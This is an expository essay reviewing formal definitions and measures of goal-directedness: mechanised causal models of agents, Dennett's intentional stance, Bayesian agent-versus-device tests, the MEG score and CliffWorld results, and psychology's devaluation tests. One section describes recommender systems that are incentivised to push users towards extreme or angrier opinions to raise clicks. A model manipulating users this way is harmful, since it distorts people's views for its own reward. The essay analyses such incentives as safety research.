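1. The behaviour's mechanism still responds to the outcome's mechanism after someone has cut the outcome off from everything it affects.
2. The behaviour's mechanism no longer responds to the outcome's mechanism once someone has cut the behaviour off from everything it affects.

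The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first condition. Position affects only whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the experimenters cut that link by handing out cheese on half of all trials, wherever the mouse ends up. When they then change p from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse has no reason to change its policy. Position is therefore an instrumental goal, one the mouse pursues only because it leads to something else. If the mouse liked the right-hand square for its own sake, perhaps because it was warm, it would still respond to the ice after the cut, and position would be a terminal goal.

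The arrow from the cheese to the policy meets both conditions. The first holds because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut. (In a model that included the mouse's hunger, the cheese might also be a means.) To check the second, the experimenters move the mouse to a random square on every trial. The mouse then has no reason to prefer either direction, so its policy no longer changes when the cheese moves.

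The second condition matters because some things respond to a change, but not for the sake of anything. If the mouse were replaced by a marble and the cheese were heavy enough to tilt the floor, moving the cheese to the left would make the marble roll left. The marble would still start rolling left if someone caught it on every trial and put it down at a random spot, so the arrow is not terminal.

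### From experiments to agents

The first of the paper's three algorithms draws the arrows. For every ordered pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed by intervention, varies the first and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. The mouse's model has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables, so there are thirty pairs, and each needs testing under many settings of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient methods exist. The algorithm then applies the two conditions to every arrow between mechanisms.

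The second algorithm identifies the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or indirectly, belong to the same agent. Everything else is a chance variable. For the mouse, the algorithm correctly classifies its choice as a decision, its position as chance and the cheese as a utility. If a model contains no terminal arrows, as when X causes Y and Y causes Z, the algorithm finds no agents.

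The result is a game graph, a diagram that game theorists use to show who decides what, with what information and for what payoff. The third algorithm does the reverse, deriving the arrows between mechanisms from a game graph.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph if the system meets five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. In particular, every decision can affect at least one of that agent's own utilities.
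2. Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, whatever mechanism interventions the experimenters make.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
5. The experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

The third assumption is needed even for the mouse. When cheese arrives at random, going left and going right are equally good, so a mouse that changed its choice for no reason would seem to be responding to the ice.

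The theorem shows that if a system already consists of agents playing a game, experiments of this kind would identify those agents. It does not show that everything that passes the test is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make that claim separately and describe it as their more philosophical contribution.

The second assumption is also demanding, because real animals do not always maximise. An easily satisfied mouse, for example, might keep going right as long as it gets cheese at least one time in five. At p = 0.75, the mouse slips often enough that going right brings cheese at least a quarter of the time, even if the cheese is always on the left. Moving the cheese would therefore never change the mouse's policy, and the experimenters would also have to clear the ice to discover what it wanted.

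Kenton and colleagues state weaker conditions under which the method will still find a decision, though it may also misclassify other things as decisions. The model must include the utility or something on the causal path to it, and this must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenters must also be able to make changes that would alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. The example of the easily satisfied mouse shows why failing to find a decision is weak evidence that there is none, unless the experimenters have tried a wide range of changes.

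### Correcting earlier diagrams

Kenton and colleagues use the method to find mistakes in diagrams that researchers had drawn by hand. One mistake concerns systems that recommend content online. A system that earns a reward for every click might push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, and others proposed rewarding such a system for predicted clicks instead. The prediction would come from a model of the user's original opinions, so changing the user's opinions would not raise the reward. Their diagram therefore implied that the system had no incentive to influence opinions.

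Whether this is right depends on where the user model comes from. Suppose the developers train it on past users' clicks, as is common, and angry videos made some of those users angrier and so more likely to click. The model will then predict more clicks for angry videos, and the system will recommend them. If people reacted differently to angry videos, the click records would be different, and so would the predictions and recommendations. The mechanised model therefore has arrows from how opinions change to how the system computes predicted clicks, and from there to the system's policy. The original diagram could not show these arrows.

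Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. That reading is fairly generous, because the policy responds to people's reactions only through the predictions. If the developers froze the user model, the system would ignore any later change in how people react. But Kenton and colleagues' criticism of the diagram does not depend on this reading. The same diagram fits a user model built from past clicks and one built in some other way, although the two have different implications for safety. They conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if no mechanism responds to another, except for the mechanisms of decisions.

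The second example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In an actor-critic system, one component, the actor, chooses an action, and another, the critic, scores each available action by predicting its reward. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility Y is the critic's score for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the score matches the reward.

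Suppose the critic scores two actions at 5 and 3, and the actor chooses the first. The experimenters then change the world so that the first action earns only 1. The critic's utility falls to −(1 − 5)² = −16 until it lowers that score to 1. The actor then switches to the second action. If the experimenters instead hold the critic's scores at 5 and 3, the actor keeps choosing the first action. The critic therefore responds directly to how actions affect the world, and the actor responds only through the critic's scores.

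The researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, which implies that the system is not trying to influence either. This is clearly wrong about the system as a whole. The algorithms find two agents with different utilities, so single-agent analysis does not apply. Alternatively, one can leave out the critic and model the whole system as one agent that changes the state of the world as a means of getting reward.

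Distinguishing mechanisms from object-level variables also clarifies what a program knows when people can override it. If a human sometimes replaces the program's action, the program can learn how often this happens and adapt its policy. But it may not be able to see whether the human will override the action it is about to take. An earlier diagram by Eric Langlois and Everitt showed the policy as an object-level variable, which could suggest that the program can see this.

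### Where the algorithms fail

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that violate their first assumption. One is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot have the same utility but only the human knows what the human prefers, so the robot has to learn this by watching. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent because it distinguishes agents by their utilities. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might also take memory into account, since one agent making all the decisions would normally remember its own preferences.

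In the other example, an agent's decision does not affect its own utility directly. Suppose Ann decides how loudly to play music each evening, and this affects only Bob's comfort. Bob decides whether to go out, and Ann prefers to have the flat to herself. He leaves before the music starts, so that evening's volume cannot affect his decision. But if he knows she usually plays loudly, he will usually go out. Ann's habit therefore gets her the flat to herself, even though no single evening's music does. The algorithm classifies both her choice of volume and her utility as chance variables.

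This second failure is more a flaw in the algorithm than in the idea behind it. If Ann plays loudly to drive Bob out, she would turn the music down if he stopped reacting, so she seems to satisfy the informal definition. The theorem excludes her because it assumes that agents do not exploit their policy's effect on other people's policies. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do this.

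### Does the definition depend on awareness?

Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse changes its policy if it is "aware" that the cheese has moved. This looks like a problem for anyone who hoped to define agency without mentioning minds, because if awareness is a mental state, the definition uses one mental notion to explain another.

They answer that the mouse could become aware through repeated trials, and in the paper's appendix they illustrate this with a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The machines' odds affect the payout in the first round, and that payout affects the program's policy in the second. If the modeller leaves the first round out of the diagram, the chain becomes a single arrow from the odds to the policy. "Aware" is then shorthand for this causal chain through past payouts, whether or not the program experiences anything.

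This works well for slot machines and mice, but the experimenters still have to decide how much exposure is enough. If a system does not adapt after a hundred trials, someone who considers it an agent can always say that it has not yet had a proper chance to learn. The claim that it would adapt if suitably informed then cannot be refuted, at least if "suitably" means "in whatever way would make it adapt". The experimenters can avoid this by fixing the number and type of trials in advance, but then whether something counts as an agent depends partly on their choice.

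The mental term is harder to remove when people make decisions they will never repeat. Kenton and colleagues note that one can simply tell a human about a change, but telling someone that a lift is broken will send her to the stairs only if she understands and believes this. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* argues that Wright's analysis easily accommodates certain counterexamples to his critic Porpora's analysis. However, it suggests that the way common sense deals with some of these counterexamples points to a close connection between goal-directedness and notions such as belief and desire. A reductionist could try to analyse belief in terms of further counterfactuals, but that is a much larger project than defining agency.

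Impossible goals are probably the best case for the objection. Nissen used them against Wright, and they are difficult for this definition too. A man might try to square the circle with a ruler and compass. No intervention could make this possible, so we cannot ask what he would do if his drawing had that effect. We can ask whether he would stop if he understood the proof that it cannot be done, but understanding the proof would change only his beliefs about the effects of his drawing. His behaviour depends on what he thinks his actions will achieve, and a definition in terms of their actual effects leaves this out.

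### The leaking hose

Wright also applied his approach to functions. Roughly, he held that a thing's function is the result that explains why the thing is there. Boorse, in *Wright on functions*, replied with the example of a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. The gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the hose, so the leak is there because it releases gas. On Wright's analysis, releasing gas would be the leak's function. Some later theorists hold that a part has a function if it contributes to a complex system and thereby to its own survival. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that this view also counts too many things as functions, and that three attempts to prevent this fail.

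The hose is just as much of a problem for Wright's analysis of goals, because leaking tends to keep the hose leaking, and the hose goes on leaking because of that tendency. The hose also seems to satisfy the informal version of the counterfactual definition. If the gas had been harmless, a scientist would have sealed the hose, so the hose would have behaved differently if its behaviour had had different effects.

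The formal definition gives a better answer. The first model to consider follows the hose hour by hour. The leak at noon releases gas, the gas knocks out the scientist, nobody seals the hose, and it is still leaking at one o'clock. These are all object-level variables. The mechanism for the leak is a rule such as "gas escapes if there is a hole and the tap is on". If the gas were harmless, the scientist would seal the hole before one o'clock, but the rule would stay the same. Since no mechanism responds to another, the model contains no agent.

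Someone could object that the slot-machine example merged its rounds, and that we should do the same for the hose. The model would then have just two object-level variables, whether the hose is leaking and whether the scientists are unconscious. The mechanism for the leak would be how much of the year the hose spends leaking, which does depend on how the gas affects people. The arrow representing this dependence also meets the first condition for being terminal, because the scientists' unconsciousness affects nothing else in the model.

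The hose fails the second condition, however, so it is not an agent in this model either. Suppose the scientists' state no longer depends on the hose. If fumes from a faulty boiler keep them unconscious all year, the hose leaks all year. If the boiler works and the gas is harmless, they seal the hose on the first day. The leak still responds to the scientists' state even though leaking no longer affects it. The mouse, by contrast, stopped responding to the cheese when its choices no longer affected whether it got any.

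Boorse's own account of goals also excludes the hose. *Further Notes on Functions* (Grim, 1977) quotes this account, which says that behaviour is directed at a goal if the goal requires it and if, within some range of circumstances, the behaviour would have changed as the goal required. The hose fails the second condition because it would not spray any harder if a scientist arrived in a gas mask.

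Grim objects that this requires too much of people. Someone may do something easy to achieve a goal but would give up the goal if achieving it took strenuous effort. He is plainly pursuing the goal, even though he would not change his behaviour in the way it required. The definition from Kenton and colleagues fits this case better. If he learned that the easy thing did not work, he would stop doing it, and stopping is a response to its consequences even though it does not get him closer to the goal.

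Grim also imagines a cat whose only aim is to look sinister, which is why she crouches by a mousehole with her claws out. Boorse required an internal mechanism that normally guides the cat's pursuit of her actual goal, but not of other goals her behaviour might serve. This cat fails his condition because the aim of looking sinister guides everything she does, including catching mice. We can identify her goal more easily by asking what her crouching depends on. She would presumably stay if she learned that there were no mice, and leave if she learned that crouching made her look sweet.

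A laboratory full of hoses is a harder case than a single hose. Suppose new leaks appear every day, half of them noxious and half harmless. The scientists quickly seal the harmless leaks but can never get near the noxious ones, so almost all the remaining leaks are noxious. If they put on masks and sealed the noxious leaks first, most of the remaining leaks would be harmless. If they sealed leaks at random, the mixture would stay at half and half however fast they worked. The arrow from how leaks get sealed to the mixture of gases therefore meets both conditions, and the algorithm would classify the type of gas as a decision and staying unsealed as its utility.

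Kenton and colleagues could treat this as a false positive, since their theorem does not cover systems that violate its assumptions, or they could accept it as a very simple case of adaptation by selection. MacDermott and colleagues count evolution as a way that agents adapt, following Dennett, who calls agents that adapt this way Darwinian. Unlike a species, though, the laboratory never produces a new kind of leak and only keeps the ones that nobody can seal.

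## Goals as whatever best predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett, from whom Kenton and colleagues took the phrase "moved by reasons", proposed a different test for an agent. He argued in *True Believers* (1981) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it had them. On this view, we can learn what the cat at the mousehole wants by finding the goal that best predicts its behaviour, without interfering with it. Dennett had introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and computer scientists have since turned it into formulas.

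### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. When we take the physical stance, we use the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. When we take the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed. We can then predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we would have to go back to physics if the clock were pumped full of liquid helium.

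Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent. We first assume it has the beliefs it ought to have, which are roughly all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. We then add the desires it ought to have, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires given its beliefs. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as that the person heard it from someone who is usually right.

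The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and it also works on most other mammals, chess computers and even clams, which stay shut as long as they "believe" there is danger nearby. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to take the best path to the ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking a worse one, so a water pump is safer with a better and more obvious path beside it.

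Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, even though the intentional stance seems to work on it. He could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. It would then be rational for the lectern to stay put, which it does. But this description gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

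This answer makes agency look like a product of our ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything on Wall Street from the particles alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that they would still miss something "perfectly objective". They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that he could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or that somebody else could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market.

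The Martians therefore miss certain counterfactuals, but these differ from the ones Kenton and colleagues test. Dennett is interested in how much could vary while the result stayed the same, which is closer to Nagel's plasticity than to sensitivity to consequences.

### Which patterns are real

Dennett defended the reality of such patterns at greater length in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six frames of 900 dots each, using a program that draws five black bars and then adds varying amounts of random noise. Listing the colour of every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If the frame is fairly clean, describing the bars and listing the dots that don't fit takes far fewer. In the noisiest frame, there are so many exceptions that mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone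 ever thinks of that description.

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a single rule, provides a case closer to belief. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer in it out of trillions of cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to every cell or by looking for a good chess move. Looking for a good move is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less calculation.

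Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is rarely wrong. Both may get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide that only one pattern is real. He calls his position mild realism. It is weaker than the view of Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs were real only if the brain contained matching structures, and stronger than the view of Richard Rorty, who thought the pattern was only in the eye of the beholder.

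A critic can object that almost any data set has many descriptions a few bits shorter than the data itself, so far too many patterns will count as real. For goals, this means that a system may have several at once, and we need a way to measure how well each predicts its behaviour.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation that compares two hypotheses about how a system produces outputs from inputs. If it is a device, some rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it chooses the outputs that serve a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo also just reacts to its input, but describing its goal as winning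 at Go is much easier than listing its weights.

Each hypothesis covers many possibilities. The agent hypothesis covers every goal on a list, combined with every level of competence. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over the goals and over the values of ε. The device hypothesis is an average over rules. Each average assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer recorded, which we can call A for the agent hypothesis and B for the device hypothesis. If the hypotheses were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

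Probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + B)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows over 100 trillion rules. Each number in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability a hypothesis gave the triangle's moves, so lower numbers mean better predictions. A difference of 1 between two hypotheses multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

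| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The slow route still looks like an agent's because that balloon was hard to reach, and few simple rules would have led to it. The route that changes direction looks like an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent hypothesis scored 92.14 and the device hypothesis did better. The random walk was rated 92% likely to be a device, but neither hypothesis predicted it well. Giving every move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.63,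 which is better than both.

The answer depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how probable the observer takes each to be at the start, so Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective. In their most general version, any computer program can be a device, and shorter programs are more probable. But a fairly short program could work out the best action for a goal, so the device hypothesis would never predict behaviour much worse than the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. Everything might then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning. To compensate, they suggest making complicated goals less probable.

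Kenton and colleagues object that the method cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours. Suppose a mouse goes right twenty times and the cheese is on the right every time. If a device can respond only to the cheese's position, the formulas from the grid experiments give this record a probability of 1/21 whether the mouse is a device or an agent. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then exactly one half, and would stay there after a thousand trials. "Go right" is already about as short as a description can be, so mentioning the cheese cannot shorten it.

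This objection is weaker if the cheese moves. Suppose the cheese is on each side for ten of the twenty trials and the mouse always follows it. The record still has a probability of 1/21 under the agent hypothesis, but only 1/121 under the device hypothesis, which now needs a separate response for each cheese position. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 85%. For a clockwork toy that went right on all twenty trials, the same probability would fall to about 0.003%.

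Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. Their example is the rock that blocks the pipe, which is not ideal because "stays where it is" describes the rock very well as a device. A jagged rock that happened to fit a jagged pipe exactly would be more of a problem. If we treat its shape as its output, "whatever shape blocks this pipe" is a much shorter description than a list of every bump, so the rock would look like an agent even though it fit by luck.

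### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops Dennett's idea differently. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To calculate the score, we need to know what behaviour to expect from something that pursues that utility function. An agent can pursue a goal imperfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when the choice is certain. Together, these policies make up the maximum entropy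 policy set.

Let π be the policy we are measuring, π′ a policy from the maximum entropy set, and n the number of options at a decision D. Then:

MEG(π) = the maximum, over all π′, of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces. The term log π′ is higher when π′ assigns a higher probability to the action taken, and log(1/n) is the score for random guessing. All logarithms are natural.

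For a single decision, all the policies in the set have the same form. The probability of choosing d after observing s is:

π′(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

The sum in the denominator covers every option d′. MacDermott and colleagues call β the rationality parameter. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β rises, the model policy increasingly favours better options, and at β = ∞ it always takes the best. Negative values favour worse options. Computing MEG requires finding the β that best predicts the real policy. This is also the β at which the model policy and the real one have the same expected utility. For a series of decisions, the calculation works backwards from the last one, but β has the same role.

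Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, each with probability one half, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6. The model policy goes towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The score is then:

Prediction from the goal = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

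Random guessing = log(1/2) = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the model with β = ∞ predicts it perfectly. The prediction then scores log 1 = 0, and MEG is 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence for a goal. Suppose the first mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 trials out of 20. This record is about 47 times as probable under the model policy as under random choice. For the perfect mouse, this factor doubles with every trial and reaches about a million after 20 trials.

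### Properties of the score

The scale of the utility function doesn't affect MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same when we multiply the utilities by any nonzero number and add a constant, so 2 and −2, or 10 and 0, would represent the mouse's preferences just as well. They built MEG on Brian Ziebart's method for inferring goals from behaviour, where scale can matter. If we fixed β at 1, the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 would score 0.17. Doubling the utilities would lower its score to −0.13, which is worse than random guessing. Letting β vary solves the problem, because halving β cancels the doubling.

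Since the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues think this is appropriate for a measure of how unlikely it is that a policy's results are accidental. They add that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random.

Without that change, the score is never negative. It is zero for a completely random policy. Its upper limit is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, and a policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal one. Larger problems therefore allow higher scores. The limit is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 2.77 for two choices, each among four options.

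A policy always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. If there is no cheese, all policies do equally well, so the maximum entropy set contains only the random one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. But they are equal only because none is goal-directed towards it. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result depends on how one models this. The definition gives zero here too, as long as both directions lead to the same utility.

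A score of zero is harder to accept for Scheffler's cat, which crouches by a hole that no mouse will ever leave. The cat is plainly hunting, but it scores zero for catching mice because nothing it does affects whether it catches one. A modeller could fix this by giving the model a chance, however small, that a mouse appears, since scale doesn't affect the score. The score would then depend on how well the cat's behaviour would work in a situation that never arises.

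When nobody knows what a system might be pursuing, MacDermott and colleagues choose a target variable, consider every utility function over that variable, and take the highest score. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, they need to consider only three kinds of function: those that rank getting it above not getting it, those that rank it below, and those that rank the two equally.

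MacDermott and colleagues use this version to prove a theorem about intermediate goals. If knowing a decision doesn't help us predict a later outcome once we know the value of some intermediate variable, then the decision scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. The proof gives each value of the intermediate variable a utility equal to the average utility of what follows from it. These utilities predict the decision as well as the utilities of the outcome did. They infer that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow, so an observer can find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a week.

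The icy floor from the previous section meets this condition, because the mouse's choice can only affect whether it gets the cheese by changing its position. The mouse therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese. The experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe would identify position as instrumental, but MEG cannot make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues call such goals "pseudo-terminal". The theorem does not apply if the cheese moves and the mouse can see it. A mouse that follows the cheese to either side scores 0.69 for the cheese and zero for its position, because it favours neither side.

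### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of four squares by ten. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row. At each step, the wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They calculated one score for this reward and another for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

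One experiment tested increasingly random policies. When the agent departed from the best action 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true reward. That score fell to 0.20 at 50% and was below 0.01 from 70% onwards. Over the same range, the score for the best-fitting function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to a region of up to four.

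| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Easier goals tend to score lower because more policies do well at them, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at the goal. For example, a mouse that can go in four directions scores log 4 = 1.39 if only one direction leads to cheese and the mouse always takes it. If two directions lead to cheese and the mouse always takes the same one, the score is log(1/2) − log(1/4) = 0.69, because the model can only divide its prediction equally between the two. If all four lead to cheese, the score is zero.

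A utility function that rewarded only the direction the mouse actually takes would still give 1.39. Similarly, in CliffWorld, the optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares even when the goal region was longer, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the true reward did.

Not all the results fit this explanation. The score for the true reward rises again at length 4, although the task is even easier. At length 1, the function found by the search scores lower than the true reward, which should be impossible if the network can represent the true reward and the search finds the best function. But the search can get stuck before then, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result only as a lower bound.

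It is also surprising that an optimal policy scores 37.8 while one that departs from the best action only 10% of the time scores 2.4. One reason may be that the second policy makes mistakes as often beside the cliff as elsewhere, whereas the maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

### The mouse that always goes right

A policy can get the highest possible MEG without any sensitivity to consequences. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse always goes right. This is the only optimal policy, so the model with β = ∞ predicts every move:

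MEG = log 1 − log(1/2) = 0.69

No choice between two options can score higher. A clockwork toy that can only turn right gets the same score, although it would turn right wherever the cheese was, and the algorithms from Kenton and colleagues would not classify its turn as a decision. MEG depends only on behaviour in the situations that actually arise, where the toy and the mouse behave identically.

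Dennett would probably not count the toy as an agent, because "it always turns right" predicts its behaviour as well as any goal could. He excluded the lectern for a similar reason. MEG compares a goal's predictions only with random guessing. The method from Orseau and colleagues also compares them with the predictions of simple rules, so it leaves the probability that the toy is an agent at one half.

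Dennett also expected complex believers to respond to change. He imagines giving a thermostat eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, and letting it buy its own fuel. If this machine were moved to new surroundings, it would in effect notice and adjust its internal state. But he presents this as something that happens as systems become more complex, not as part of the definition of an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a MEG score may not hold under new conditions. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so meet different situations afterwards. The researchers suggest, but leave to future work, calculating MEG on interventional distributions, meaning the behaviour a system produces after experimenters have changed its situation. This should distinguish a true goal, which would keep predicting the behaviour across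 such changes, from a spurious one that predicts it only in the original conditions.

The toy's score would depend heavily on the choice of intervention. If the experimenters move the cheese permanently to the left, the mouse learns to go left and the toy does not. Both still score 0.69, because the toy now misses the cheese as reliably as it used to get it. Only the version of the score with a minus sign distinguishes them. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on each side half the time, where the mouse can see it, the mouse can follow it and score 0.69, while the toy scores zero. But if they put it on the right nine times in ten, the toy still scores 0.37.

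Moving the cheese would not be enough to detect a cleverer toy that always turned towards the smell of cheese. The experimenters would also have to change the effect of its turns, perhaps by making the floor icy enough to reverse them, and give it time to adapt.

The score also depends on the choice of target variable. The simple toy gets the top score for ending up on the right, even when its score for the cheese is zero. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness can get the maximum score for its own actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would reveal little.

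A system can also be sensitive to consequences and still have a very low MEG. For example, a mouse that learns which side the cheese is on and then chooses that side with probability 0.55 has an MEG of only 0.005. Its policy still changes whenever the cheese changes sides, so an experimenter with enough trials would detect the dependence. MacDermott and colleagues consider it an advantage that MEG comes in degrees and does not require mechanism variables, which they regard as arbitrary.

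Two papers from 2025 also deal with measuring goal-directedness, but neither extends MEG to interventions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* proposes a different measure, which compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. An agent that builds a poor tower because it is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does its best. The measure therefore separates effort from ability, but it only applies to a task that someone has already specified.

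Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MEG for modelling a single agent whose utility does not depend on anyone else's decisions. If two mice race for the same cheese, each has to predict the other, and solving such games takes exponentially more work as the number of possible decisions grows. They also ask how to distinguish the goal of eating cheese from narrower goals, such as eating one particular piece. MEG cannot distinguish these goals if they predict the same behaviour. An experimenter could at least swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still runs.

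## Tests in animals, people and language models

Long before computer scientists wrote formulas for goal-directedness, psychologists were changing animals' rewards to find out what the animals wanted. In psychology, an action is goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value or when it stops producing the outcome. An action that continues regardless is a habit. This definition is counterfactual, like the one from Kenton and colleagues, but it tests separately whether an animal still wants the outcome and whether it knows how to get it.

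### Spoiling the outcome or breaking the link

An outcome devaluation test has three stages. First, an animal learns to earn a reward, for example by pressing a lever for food. Next, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. Finally, the animal gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. As *Investigating habits* explains, an animal that presses because it expects the food should now press less. If pressing is more like a reflex triggered by the sight of the lever, making the food less attractive should make no difference.

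The final stage leaves out the food because even a purely habitual animal could learn to stop pressing if every press delivered food that now disgusted it. Without the food, the animal has to combine two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food makes it sick. Animals press less anyway when no food comes, so the experimenter compares these animals with others that have not learned to associate the food with sickness.

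Contingency degradation leaves the food alone and changes what pressing does. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the traditional measure of how much an action helps:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose, for illustration, that a session is divided into one-second intervals, and an animal gets a pellet in one in ten of the intervals in which it presses and in none of the others. ΔP is then 0.1. If the experimenter also gives a free pellet in one in ten of the intervals without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Pressing is followed by the same food as often as before, but the animal would get just as much by not pressing. L. J. Hammond used this method on rats in 1980 and found that they pressed less when unearned rewards became as likely as earned ones. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López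 and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher version in which responding prevents the reward, which makes ΔP negative.

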